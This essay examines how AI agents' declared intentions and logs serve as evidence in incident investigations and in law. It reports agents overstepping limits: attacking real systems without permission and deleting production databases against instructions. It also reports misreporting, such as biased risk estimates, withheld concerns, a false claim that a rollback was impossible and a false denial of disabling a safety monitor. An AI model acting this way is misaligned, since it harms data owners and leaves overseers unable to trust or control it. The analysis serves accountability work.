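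Declarations are therefore better evidence of wrongdoing than of innocence, as long as agents usually give an innocent reason for improper acts and rarely make false admissions. The 25 per cent matches the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the hint test, and the other rates are invented. A hint in an exam question differs from a forbidden reason for a payment, so the rate for a real agent would have to be measured.

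The result is sensitive to both assumptions. If an agent admitted 90 per cent of its improper reasons, close to the best rate that Young found, an innocent declaration would lower the probability that the reason was improper from 10 to about 1 per cent, which would be strong evidence in the company's favour. If the agent instead admitted 25 per cent of improper reasons but also made false admissions in 10 per cent of proper cases, an admission would raise that probability only to about 22 per cent. False admissions could come from a confused model or from an operator that wants to blame its software vendor.

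The calculation also treats the rates as fixed. If an operator starts refusing every action whose stated reason looks suspicious, admissions may become rarer, and their absence will be even weaker evidence. The rates may also differ by type of influence, as they did for DeepSeek-R1 between harmful and helpful hints.

An investigator also cannot treat declarations as if they came from separate witnesses. If they were independent, ten innocent declarations would reduce a 10 per cent suspicion to below 1 per cent. But when the same model writes all ten under the same hidden influence, the later ones may add almost no evidence.

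For the supplier payment, the likelihood ratio depends on which question the declaration is used to answer. The agent would have declared "pay approved invoice 1187", with an instruction as its basis, whether the account belonged to the supplier or to the fraudster. The ratio is therefore 1 for the question of whether the account was genuine, and the declaration should not change anyone's view on that question.

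## Investigating real incidents from agents' own records

Investigators rarely know the error rates behind such a calculation after a real incident. They typically have one transcript and have to work out from it what the agent took to be true and why it went ahead. Anthropic did this in 2026 with records of its own models and reversed part of its first conclusion within six weeks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which versions of the company's Claude model gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The models' instructions described a fictional exercise with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not define which systems were in scope.

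### From a stated belief to biased reasoning

The transcripts contained the models' reasoning traces, tool calls and results for runs of 10 to 34 hours. The traces often described the internet as a simulation. In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic therefore treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

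The later assessment added three kinds of evidence. Researchers cut off a copy of the transcript at chosen points and asked the model a question. They edited the evidence the model saw and re-ran it to see whether it acted differently. They also used interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a model's internal activity into words.

The most worrying results concerned Claude Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of this model each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its traces from the incident, the model clearly made that judgement only about 1 per cent of the time. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the copies had to answer the question while the original model could ignore it, as it did 27 per cent of the time. But the original model treated the other 72 per cent as part of the simulation,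 so it also interpreted the same evidence differently. This is the main basis for the finding of biased reasoning.

The finding of recklessness depends more on the re-runs. (Anthropic uses the word to mean a tendency to pursue a task even when this could cause harm, which is not the legal standard.) At one decision point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11 per cent of re-runs, and in about 88 per cent when there were clearer signs of a real system. It went ahead in about 45 per cent with or without them. If the model had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it act less often. Only an explicit statement that the connection led to the live internet stopped the planned action, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22 per cent of re-runs.

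It is harder to tell whether the model was sincere. Soon after it committed to its plan, about 88 per cent of its answers to researchers' questions acknowledged possible effects on real systems, but that share later fell to almost none. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when the question was described as a private note, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent without any new evidence. If agents lowered their risk estimates whenever a higher one might stop them from acting, the estimates in their declarations would be poor warnings.

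The interpretability tools gave weaker evidence. In 234 actions, the model wrote in its trace that the environment was simulated. For 44 of these, one tool's description of the model's internal activity included a sign that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents. This finding depends mainly on the transcripts, since Anthropic describes no separate experiment on concealment. The transcripts are good evidence against actions such as deleting a log, which would appear among the tool calls, but they are less useful for judging what a model left unsaid. The private-note result suggests that Mythos 5 withheld some of its concerns from people. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

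### What a declaration would have added

If Mythos 5 had written a declaration before each action, it would probably have repeated that the environment was simulated, and an auditor might have reached the July conclusion. Anthropic saw a similar effect when it tested a monitor, a model that reviews transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning traces and about 50 per cent when researchers removed them.

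Stated reasons can also help a monitor detect harm. In the incident involving an unreleased research model, the same monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not noticed it and written about it.

The incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 gives a closer comparison with a declared-intent record. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was taking part in the exercise. Researchers paused the transcript and asked whether the model was authorised to continue, how likely this was and where the authorisation came from. It answered yes in 75 per cent of samples. In one of these, it gave a probability of 95 per cent and cited its participation in the exercise as the source. When the researchers then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded in every sample that its actions were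 not permitted.

The wording of the follow-up question may have encouraged that concession, since Anthropic found that phrasing affected the models' answers. But re-runs of the transcript suggest that authorisation influenced this model.

| Change to the transcript | Re-runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real target |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | About 67% |
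| A banner on the target stating that access is not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| An operator's message prohibiting access | 0% |

A declaration with fields for a basis and a confidence figure would have recorded the model's confident but mistaken belief that it was authorized. A field requiring the model to cite a specific grant for this system might have made it stop. Better still, an enforcement component could have checked for the grant independently and found none, whatever the model believed.

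Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of re-runs when a reminder about the scope of the task was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. This gives some support for asking before every action instead of once at the start.

The re-runs also show how misleading a single transcript can be. In the original run, the unreleased research model eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped its attack. When researchers re-ran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. An investigator who had only the original transcript could reasonably have concluded that the model would not knowingly attack a real company.

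### Explanations requested afterwards

Most operators cannot run experiments like these, and after an incident they often ask the agent what happened. In July 2025, a programming agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it not to change anything. Lemkin published the chat, as Tom's Hardware reports. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and made a catastrophic error.

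The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, was impossible. According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the rollback then worked. Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, so the agent's admission was correct, but it was wrong that the data could not be restored. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident register entry with an AI-generated summary, repeats this error by referring to "permanent data loss".

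Recovering the data may have put evidence at risk. According to what appears to be Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also affects the "AI conversation context". If so, an operator should export the agent's record before restoring anything.

Lemkin had already asked for something close to a declaration. According to SFist (2025), the agent admitted disregarding an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Software that refused undeclared changes could have produced the record that this instruction did not. Even then, a declaration about the deletion would not have covered the later mistaken advice about recovery.

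The agent's explanation became central to the story of another deletion, on 24 April 2026. PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software, was using the programming tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's first-hand account. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The volume held PocketOS's live data and recent backups.

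Crane asked the agent why it had done this, published the reply and called it a confession. Its claims need different kinds of confirmation.

| Claim in the agent's reply | Evidence that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Its rules prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested | The text of the rules; Crane reports that the reply was consistent with them |
| Nobody had asked for the deletion | The chat before the deletion |
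| It did not read Railway's documentation or check whether the volume was shared | The log of its tool calls |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | No direct record; re-runs could test whether this explanation is plausible |

The last claim matters most for establishing what the agent believed, but it has the least support. TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026) cautions readers that some details came from the chatbot itself. It also reports that the data was eventually recovered.

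A declaration could have changed this part of the finding. If the agent had written "delete test volume to fix credential problem" before acting, PocketOS would have had dated evidence, written before there was any damage to explain, that the agent had mistaken its target. The declaration might also have exposed the mistake if software had compared the volume with a list of live systems.

An investigator would have learned much less from such a record about why the mistake did so much damage. Crane created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and it stored backups in the same volume as the data they were meant to protect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a proposed framework for investigations, calls for system documentation and information about an agent's tools as well as its activity logs.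 It treats a misunderstanding by the agent as only one of several types of cause.

An agent's statements before and after an act can be distorted in different ways. Beforehand, the agent may favour whatever lets the task continue, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Afterwards, it knows the outcome and is answering someone who may have suggested the explanation. When Anthropic's researchers suggested to the unreleased research model that its reasoning had been biased, it at least partly agreed in every answer. That fitted the other evidence in that case, but an agent that readily agrees with criticism might also agree when the criticism is wrong. An investigator who has both statements can at least check whether the explanation changed once the damage was known.

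### Mistakes and false reports

When an agent's statement is wrong, the agent may have been mistaken, or it may have had the correct information and reported something else. To tell which, an investigator has to compare the statement with what the agent had already received or done.

The public evidence in the Replit case does not establish why the agent called the rollback impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options. A log showing that the agent had successfully tested the rollback before giving that answer would point to a false report. If the log showed that the agent had neither run a test nor checked the documentation, that would suggest it had guessed.

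An agent's denials of its own actions are easier to check because the log contains those actions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had falsely denied weakening one of the company's safety monitors, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A log that contradicts a denial proves that the denial was false, but showing that the agent meant to deceive requires further evidence.

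Mythos 5's behaviour is hard to classify as either an honest mistake or a lie. Its transcript contained evidence that it was on the real internet, and copies of the model could recognise that evidence. Yet Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. An investigator who had to choose one of the two labels would leave out the most important part of the finding, which is how the model treated the evidence it had.

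### When a company reads its own logs

Anthropic controlled the models, the transcripts and most of the analysis. Its September conclusion was less favourable to its models than the July one, which makes it more credible than a revision in the company's favour would be. But its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered this while collecting transcripts for METR, a research organisation that studies the risks of AI systems, and so found the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

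Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) reports that an outsider had already identified a software package that Mythos 5 uploaded to a public repository. This confirms part of what the model did, but not what it believed.

Investigators can have access to agents' records and still not be independent. METR (2026) describes its investigation of a separate incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, the second time to provide a fuller set of transcripts after they reported gaps. In a critical post, *METR DFIR Role*, flyingpenguin objects that OpenAI chose the 285 transcripts used on the first two visits by searching for signs of intrusion,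 and that it held redaction rights. Transcripts chosen this way can show how an intrusion happened but are a poor basis for estimating how often agents behave like this, because the search would tend to leave out runs in which an agent refrained from intruding.

Outsiders can sometimes investigate an incident without the company's logs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The edit history independently recorded what the agents had posted, but not their private reasoning.

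According to The Decoder, METR wants outsiders investigating the causes of an incident to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Running the models is especially important for checking claims about what a model believed. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's reading of it, but only someone with access to the model can reproduce the re-runs that undermined the July conclusion. A court that received only an agent's declarations would be in much the same position as Anthropic was in July.

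## Whose intent matters in law

An AI agent is not a legal person. Nobody can sue it, fine it or collect a debt from it, and the law does not attach blame to its "intent". Proof of exactly what an agent was pursuing when it acted would therefore not alone make anyone liable. A court has to identify a person or company that answers for the act, and then ask what they agreed to, knew or should have done. The agent's declaration matters only as evidence on those questions, and how much it helps depends on the type of claim.

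### Autonomy as an excuse

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a civil tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for what its website chatbot told a passenger. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that people travelling after a death in the family could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

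The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows that a record of the chatbot's declared intent might have mattered little. Moffatt's key evidence was a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A log entry giving the chatbot's goal as "explain the bereavement policy" would not have helped the airline, because Moffatt had relied on the answer and the tribunal asked what the airline had done to check it.

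California has put a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, enacted in 2025, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (how the blame should be divided). AB 316 therefore removes one defence but does not create a new claim. If the company in the payment case had a valid claim against its software vendor under Californian law, the vendor could not defend itself by arguing that the agent chose the account on its own. It could still use the agent's log to argue that the company should have telephoned the supplier. If a court put 40 per cent of the fault on the company, the company might recover only €28,800 of its €48,000.

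Australia may move in the same direction. A parliamentary committee on AI made more than 40 recommendations in its final report, delivered on 24 November 2026, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Recommendation 22 concerns agents that carry out tasks for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible. Legal frameworks must be able to hold those people or companies accountable, according to Neely's (2026) paraphrase of the recommendation in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*. The recommendation has no legal force unless the government acts on it.

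Making agents legal persons would not obviously solve the problem. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of an article by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to companies and rivers, have always operated through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An agent can act without legal status, and Rajagopalan argues that sometimes no identifiable human is in the responsible position. In those cases, a record of the agent's goal would not provide a human defendant.

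### Objective standards or attributed intent

Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended. If software has no intentions, a company might avoid those rules by letting software do the work. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, respond with two techniques that courts already use when they cannot know what somebody was thinking. A court can ascribe an intention, for example by presuming that people intend consequences they know are substantially certain. Or it can measure conduct against an external standard, such as the reasonable person standard in negligence law.

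Ayres and Balkin argue that courts should presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would instead hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonableness. They reason that when the law sometimes demands proof of a guilty mind, it mostly does so to protect human freedom, since people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may avoid lawful and valuable activities, such as criticising a politician. That reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and no fear of being sued.

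However, the people who would pay the damages have both. A US newspaper is liable for defaming a public figure only if it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, a model's developer could be liable for careless design, and might respond by blocking accurate criticism as well as false accusations. They consider the interests of people who want to receive information, and reply that the usual standard of protection is the same whether a court looks at speakers or listeners. That does not fully answer the worry that cautious developers would block accurate criticism. They work through applications only to defamation and copyright, so it is also unclear how far they would take the approach in criminal law, where punishment depends partly on whether a company was careless or dishonest.

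Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep the concept of intent but treat it as a tool for allocating responsibility. They point out that courts have never been able to observe intentions and usually infer them from conduct. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a landowner claimed he was joking when he signed a contract to sell a farm. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Gervais and Nay argue that a court could likewise treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or company behind the agent, without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

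They support this with two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a working server while the researchers introduced failures such as missing software and file errors. The agent kept the same objective in all 50 trials, even those in which it gave up. Courts often treat such persistence in a human as a sign of purpose. But the agent had been told what to build, so its persistence may show only that it follows instructions well. The experiments are also of little help in disputes where nobody knows which of several instructions an agent was following.

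Gervais and Nay criticise Ayres and Balkin for denying that AI systems can have intentions, but the two pairs differ less in practice. Both would let courts ascribe intentions, and both want people and companies to answer for what their agents do. They disagree about what a claimant would have to prove. Under an objective standard, the main issue is whether the operator acted reasonably, and the agent's declaration is useful mostly for the risks it mentions. If a court attributes the agent's apparent purpose to the operator, the stated goal could matter too, although the agent's actions would usually be better evidence of that purpose.

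The law could also attribute what an AI agent learns to the company that uses it. Agency law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their duties. If an accounts clerk had noticed something odd about the fraudster's email, the company could hardly claim ignorance. It seems strange for the law to treat the company as knowing less because it replaced the clerk with software that reads every email.

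Attributing an agent's knowledge to its operator is difficult because a clerk who notices something can understand it and tell a colleague, whereas an agent may receive a text and never draw the obvious conclusion from it. It can also be hard to decide what an agent "knew". Claude Mythos 5, for example, dismissed evidence of a real system, though separate copies of the same model recognised it. A court that attributed everything in an agent's input to its operator would come close to making the operator liable for any harm.

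### Contracts

US law has long accepted that software can make a binding contract. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents", and Baker McKenzie notes that its definition is broad enough to include current AI agents. A court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because such an agent made it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Connecticut's statute, which Ayres and Balkin quote, allows software to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what it did. A company therefore cannot escape a contract just by proving that none of its staff intended it.

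The operator can still argue that the agent had no authority. Actual authority comes from what the operator permitted, and apparent authority from what the operator led the other side to believe. An agent's declaration that it is "authorised to spend €60,000" creates neither kind of authority, although it may help an investigator find the instruction or permission that did.

Limits enforced outside the model are better evidence. Neely describes a demonstration of a ServiceNow product in which an agent could process refunds below $25. An $18 refund went through, but the software blocked a $40 request regardless of the model's reasoning. A record of this would show what the operator had allowed and that it had enforced the limit. If the agent had promised a customer $40 and the software had let the promise through, the company might still have to pay, because the customer could not have known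 about an internal limit.

Knowledge becomes more important when one side claims that the contract was a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered such a claim about automated trading in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using its own software. A fault in the exchange's systems led to trades at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed them. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) explains that the reversal was a breach of contract, even though the fault had given B2C2 a windfall.

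Quoine argued that the traders on the losing side had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew or should have known about it. The trial court accepted that those traders honestly believed the exchange had safeguards against such prices. As the law firm Kingsley Napley explains, because software had made the trades, the court then had to decide whose knowledge to attribute to B2C2, and it chose the programmer's.

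The appeal court also focused on the programmer's knowledge but extended the relevant period to run from programming until the contract was formed, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. The court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of this. Quoine could not show this, so the trades stood.

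The decision is an uncertain guide to AI agents. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that it concerned deterministic software, which always responds to the same input in the same way. A programmer who writes a fixed pricing rule has at least some idea of when it will operate, but the developer of a language model may never have thought about the type of contract in dispute. The court was also divided, and the dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, a test closer to Ayres and Balkin's objective approach.

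Suppose a supplier lists a €4,800 printer for €48 by mistake, and a company's agent orders ten after declaring "price probably an error, order before correction". If an employee read this and let the order proceed, the company would have known about the mistake before the contract was made. If nobody read it, a court following the Singapore majority would have trouble finding a programmer with the relevant knowledge. A court following Mance's approach would hardly need the declaration, since any reasonable buyer would doubt a €48 price.

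The payment to the fraudster is a simpler case, because a declared intention to pay invoice 1187 would not normally cancel the company's debt to its supplier.

### Negligence

A claimant in negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused the loss, but not that anyone intended harm. Ayres and Balkin argue that people should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If a careful clerk would call a supplier to confirm new bank details, the company should arrange for a person or a system to do so when an AI agent handles the payments.

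The declaration may help show which risks were foreseeable. US courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, a test associated with Judge Learned Hand. The agent's confidence of 0.93 implies a 7 per cent error rate, but most mistakes might be harmless or easy to correct. If one in ten mistakes lost the whole amount, the expected loss on a €48,000 payment would be €336. A telephone call that prevented half of these losses would save €168 on average and might cost €10 of an employee's time.

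The calculation makes the company look careless, but it depends on the agent's confidence, a figure that agents estimate badly. A lawyer could make much the same argument from the known frequency of invoice fraud instead. The declaration does not show that anyone was careful, so the company's best reply would be separate evidence that it took precautions, such as a record of calls.

### Product liability

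Product liability concerns the condition of the product, so the intentions of the maker and the agent are usually irrelevant. A claimant may argue that the product's design was unreasonably dangerous or that its maker gave inadequate warnings. Gervais and Nay note that US courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which made such claims difficult, but have begun to analyse some AI systems as products.

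One declaration citing an instruction reveals little about an agent's design, but thousands might show that the agent regularly accepts changed bank details without checking them. The claimant could then propose a safer design, such as software that compares each account with those on earlier invoices. New EU rules on disclosure and presumptions may make it easier to obtain such records and prove a defect.

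The company in the payment case would probably still have to rely on its contract with the vendor, because product liability mainly covers injury and damage to property, and often excludes a business's purely financial losses. The contract may cap or exclude the vendor's liability. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds more generally that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm.

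### Fraud and crime

A person's state of mind matters most in fraud and criminal cases. Fraud normally requires that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Many crimes have a similar requirement. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for US criminal law, ranks purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence as separate levels of blame.

A person's own prompts can be better evidence of intent than an agent's declaration. Romanek's *Yes, Your CEO’s AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)* describes a ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery on a $250 million earn-out, an additional payment to the seller of a business if the business meets agreed targets. The court found that the buyer had intentionally prevented the seller from earning it. A key piece of evidence was a conversation between the buyer's chief executive and an AI chatbot,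 which revealed the real reason for dismissing the seller's executives and taking control of the business.

The chatbot's replies also mattered, because it had suggested a "pressure or leverage package" and the chief executive acted on its suggestions by setting up an internal initiative called Project X. An AI system's text can therefore become evidence of a person's intent if that person reads and adopts it. The same would apply to a manager who read "skip supplier call to meet payment deadline" and approved the payment. Romanek does not think the ruling set a new legal standard, since courts have always used internal messages this way. Because the dispute was about a contract, the ruling shows how a court may establish intent but not what a criminal conviction would require.

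Intent is harder to prove if nobody read the declaration. In Gervais and Nay's second experiment, pairs of agents negotiated software licences in 100 sessions and invented budget limits and cost constraints absent from their instructions. A court might regard a false budget limit as ordinary bargaining, but an agent could use the same tactic to lie about a product's safety. An entry such as "state that the product passed testing" next to a failed test result would be strong evidence that the statement was false. Agency law might make the company pay for a misrepresentation within the agent's authority, but a criminal court would still look for a guilty person or a basis for corporate guilt.

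Gervais and Nay suggest recklessness as one solution. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A prosecutor could focus on the decision to deploy an agent in a dangerous setting without adequate safeguards, even if nobody foresaw the exact harm. But almost every operator knows that agents sometimes behave unexpectedly, and this general knowledge can't make all of them reckless. Repeated declarations warning of one particular risk would be much stronger evidence, if the prosecution could show that a responsible person knew of them.

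An agent may also be wrong about whether an act is lawful. Baker McKenzie describes an online marketplace's lawsuit against the developer of a browser agent that had used customers' accounts. At a preliminary stage, the court rejected the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to access a website. Its order against the developer is on hold during an appeal. If the appeals court upholds that reasoning, a declaration that truthfully cites the user's instruction would not prove that the agent was allowed to use the site.

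### Warnings as notice

A record of risk can hurt the company that keeps it. In law, a party had notice of a risk if it knew about the risk or had enough information that it should have known. If the agent in the payment case had detected the change of account and warned about it, the effect would depend on what happened to the warning.

| Entry | What the company did with it | Likely use in a dispute |
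|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.93, with no mention of the account | Stored it | Weak evidence of notice, since the doubt may have concerned something else |
| "Account differs from earlier invoices" | Stored it, but nobody read it | Evidence that the company should have known, if it could reasonably have set up an alert |
| The same warning | Showed it to the manager, who approved the payment | Evidence that the manager knew about the change |
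| The same warning on many earlier payments | Included it in monthly reports to directors | Evidence that the company knew of a recurring risk and accepted it |
| The same warning | Held the payment until an employee had called the supplier on a known number | Evidence that the company took reasonable care |

The company might argue that if 398 of the last 400 warnings had concerned genuine changes, a manager could reasonably expect the next change to be genuine too and ignore the warning. But two frauds in 400 still imply an expected loss of €240 on a payment of €48,000, much more than a call costs. A warning that appeared on every payment, including those to unchanged accounts, would be less damaging to the company because it would give the manager no reason to single out this payment.

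The company would owe its supplier the same amount with or without notice. Notice would mainly affect what the company could recover from others, since the vendor would blame the manager for approving the payment and an insurer might argue that the company had broken a condition of its policy. If an agent's action had injured someone outside the company, notice could also increase the company's liability and, in some legal systems, expose it to punitive damages.

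An operator may be tempted to stop recording warnings or delete them. In the Delaware case, the chief executive admitted deleting chat logs, which raised further concerns about intent and the preservation of evidence. Without the warnings, an operator would also find it harder to prove that it had acted on them.

The vendor may have notice too. If declarations from hundreds of customers reach its servers, it may be the only party that can see that the same agent often accepts changed bank details. One customer's unread warning would prove little about the vendor's knowledge, but an internal report counting such warnings could show that the vendor knew about the fault before the €48,000 payment and had time to correct it or warn its customers.

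## Admissibility and weight in court

The company would have to get such a report, or its own agent's declaration, admitted before using it at trial. In a US jury trial, the judge rules on admissibility and the jurors decide on weight. Suppose the company sues the vendor in federal court over the €48,000 and offers the declaration, with its stated confidence of 0.93, as evidence. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge may have to decide whether the declaration is genuine, whether it is hearsay and whether it amounts to expert opinion. The answers depend a good deal on what the company wants the declaration to prove.

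### Whether the entry is genuine

Under Rule 901(a), the company needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the entry is what the company claims it is. A judge who suspects a forgery should still leave the question to the jury if jurors could reasonably find the entry genuine.

Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to meet this threshold by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". A declaration involves two such systems, the model that writes the text and the enforcement component that stores it. The company can fairly easily show by testing that the component stores text accurately. Showing that the model writes accurate declarations is much harder, but the company can avoid having to do so by claiming only that the agent submitted the recorded text at the recorded time.

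Courts sometimes require proof that a record is accurate, as well as proof of its source, before they admit it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the online edition of the Texas Law Review, examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. In one, a Louisiana court relied on an earlier ruling that anyone offering Google Earth images would have to establish the service's "reliability and accuracy". A Mississippi court would not accept data on a UPS truck's movements based on certificates alone, because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. Only two of the 19 parties offering evidence had relied on Rule 901(b)(9). The alternative that courts mentioned most often was testimony from a witness who knew the system. For an AI agent's declared-intent records, that witness could be the engineer who runs the enforcement component.

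Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate from a qualified person in place of that witness, and Rule 902(14) does the same for copies that an expert has verified, usually with a hash. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) points out that a certificate does not settle whether the content is reliable. The vendor could therefore concede that the log is genuine but argue that the 0.93 in it is worthless.

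The vendor might also allege that the company used a language model to write a better declaration after the loss. Furman's committee has a working draft, Rule 901(c), for such disputes. The challenger would first need enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated the item. The party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee has held the draft back because few courts have faced the problem, and only 15 judges in a Federal Judicial Center survey reported having dealt with it. A company that had sent its auditor a checkpoint on the day of the payment would be well placed to answer the allegation.

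As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled directly on how to authenticate an AI agent's log. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, an August 2026 tutorial for lawyers, listed the first such order among the developments to watch for. The tutorial also puts up for debate the proposition that output without a model version is unauthenticated. That probably overstates the legal requirement, but recording the version is useful in practice. If the vendor has updated the model since the payment and the log does not identify the old version, an expert may test the wrong one.

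### Whether software can make a hearsay statement

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made it. But Rule 801 defines a statement as an assertion by a "person".

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of re-entering the United States illegally claimed that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. The prosecution produced a Google Earth image with a marker at the GPS coordinates of the arrest. A federal appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay, because the program had placed it automatically and no person had made the assertion. If someone had placed and labelled the marker by hand, it would have been hearsay. The court treated the risk of machine error as a matter for the rules on authentication.

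On this reasoning, the agent's declaration is not hearsay either. Furman's committee also thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

The comparison with a map marker is imperfect because Google Earth always places the same coordinates at the same point, while a declaration contains a reason, which can be mistaken, ambiguous or misleading in much the same ways as a person's. A person may also have written parts of an entry. For example, a court could treat the default confidence of 0.5 in Sato's earlier draft as the programmer's figure. If the agent copies a manager's message, "I phoned the supplier", into its explanation, the message is still the manager's statement, and it is hearsay if the company offers it to prove that the call took place.

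Some uses of these records avoid the hearsay rule, whoever the author is. If the agent had warned "account differs from earlier invoices", the vendor could offer the warning to show that the company had received it. Whether the warning was true would not matter for that purpose.

### Routine records and *Palmer v. Hoffman*

If a court treated the declaration as hearsay, the company would need an exception, most obviously Rule 803(6) for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time. The business must have kept it as part of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. The company must establish these points through a suitable witness or certificate. The opponent can still keep the record out by showing that its source, or the way the business prepared it, indicates a lack of trustworthiness.

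An agent that writes a declaration before every payment easily meets the regularity requirement. Whether an agent is "someone with knowledge" is less clear. Courts also generally expect whoever supplied the information to have had a business duty to report it accurately. If the declaration had included the new account number, the company would have had trouble meeting that requirement, because a fraudster supplied the number.

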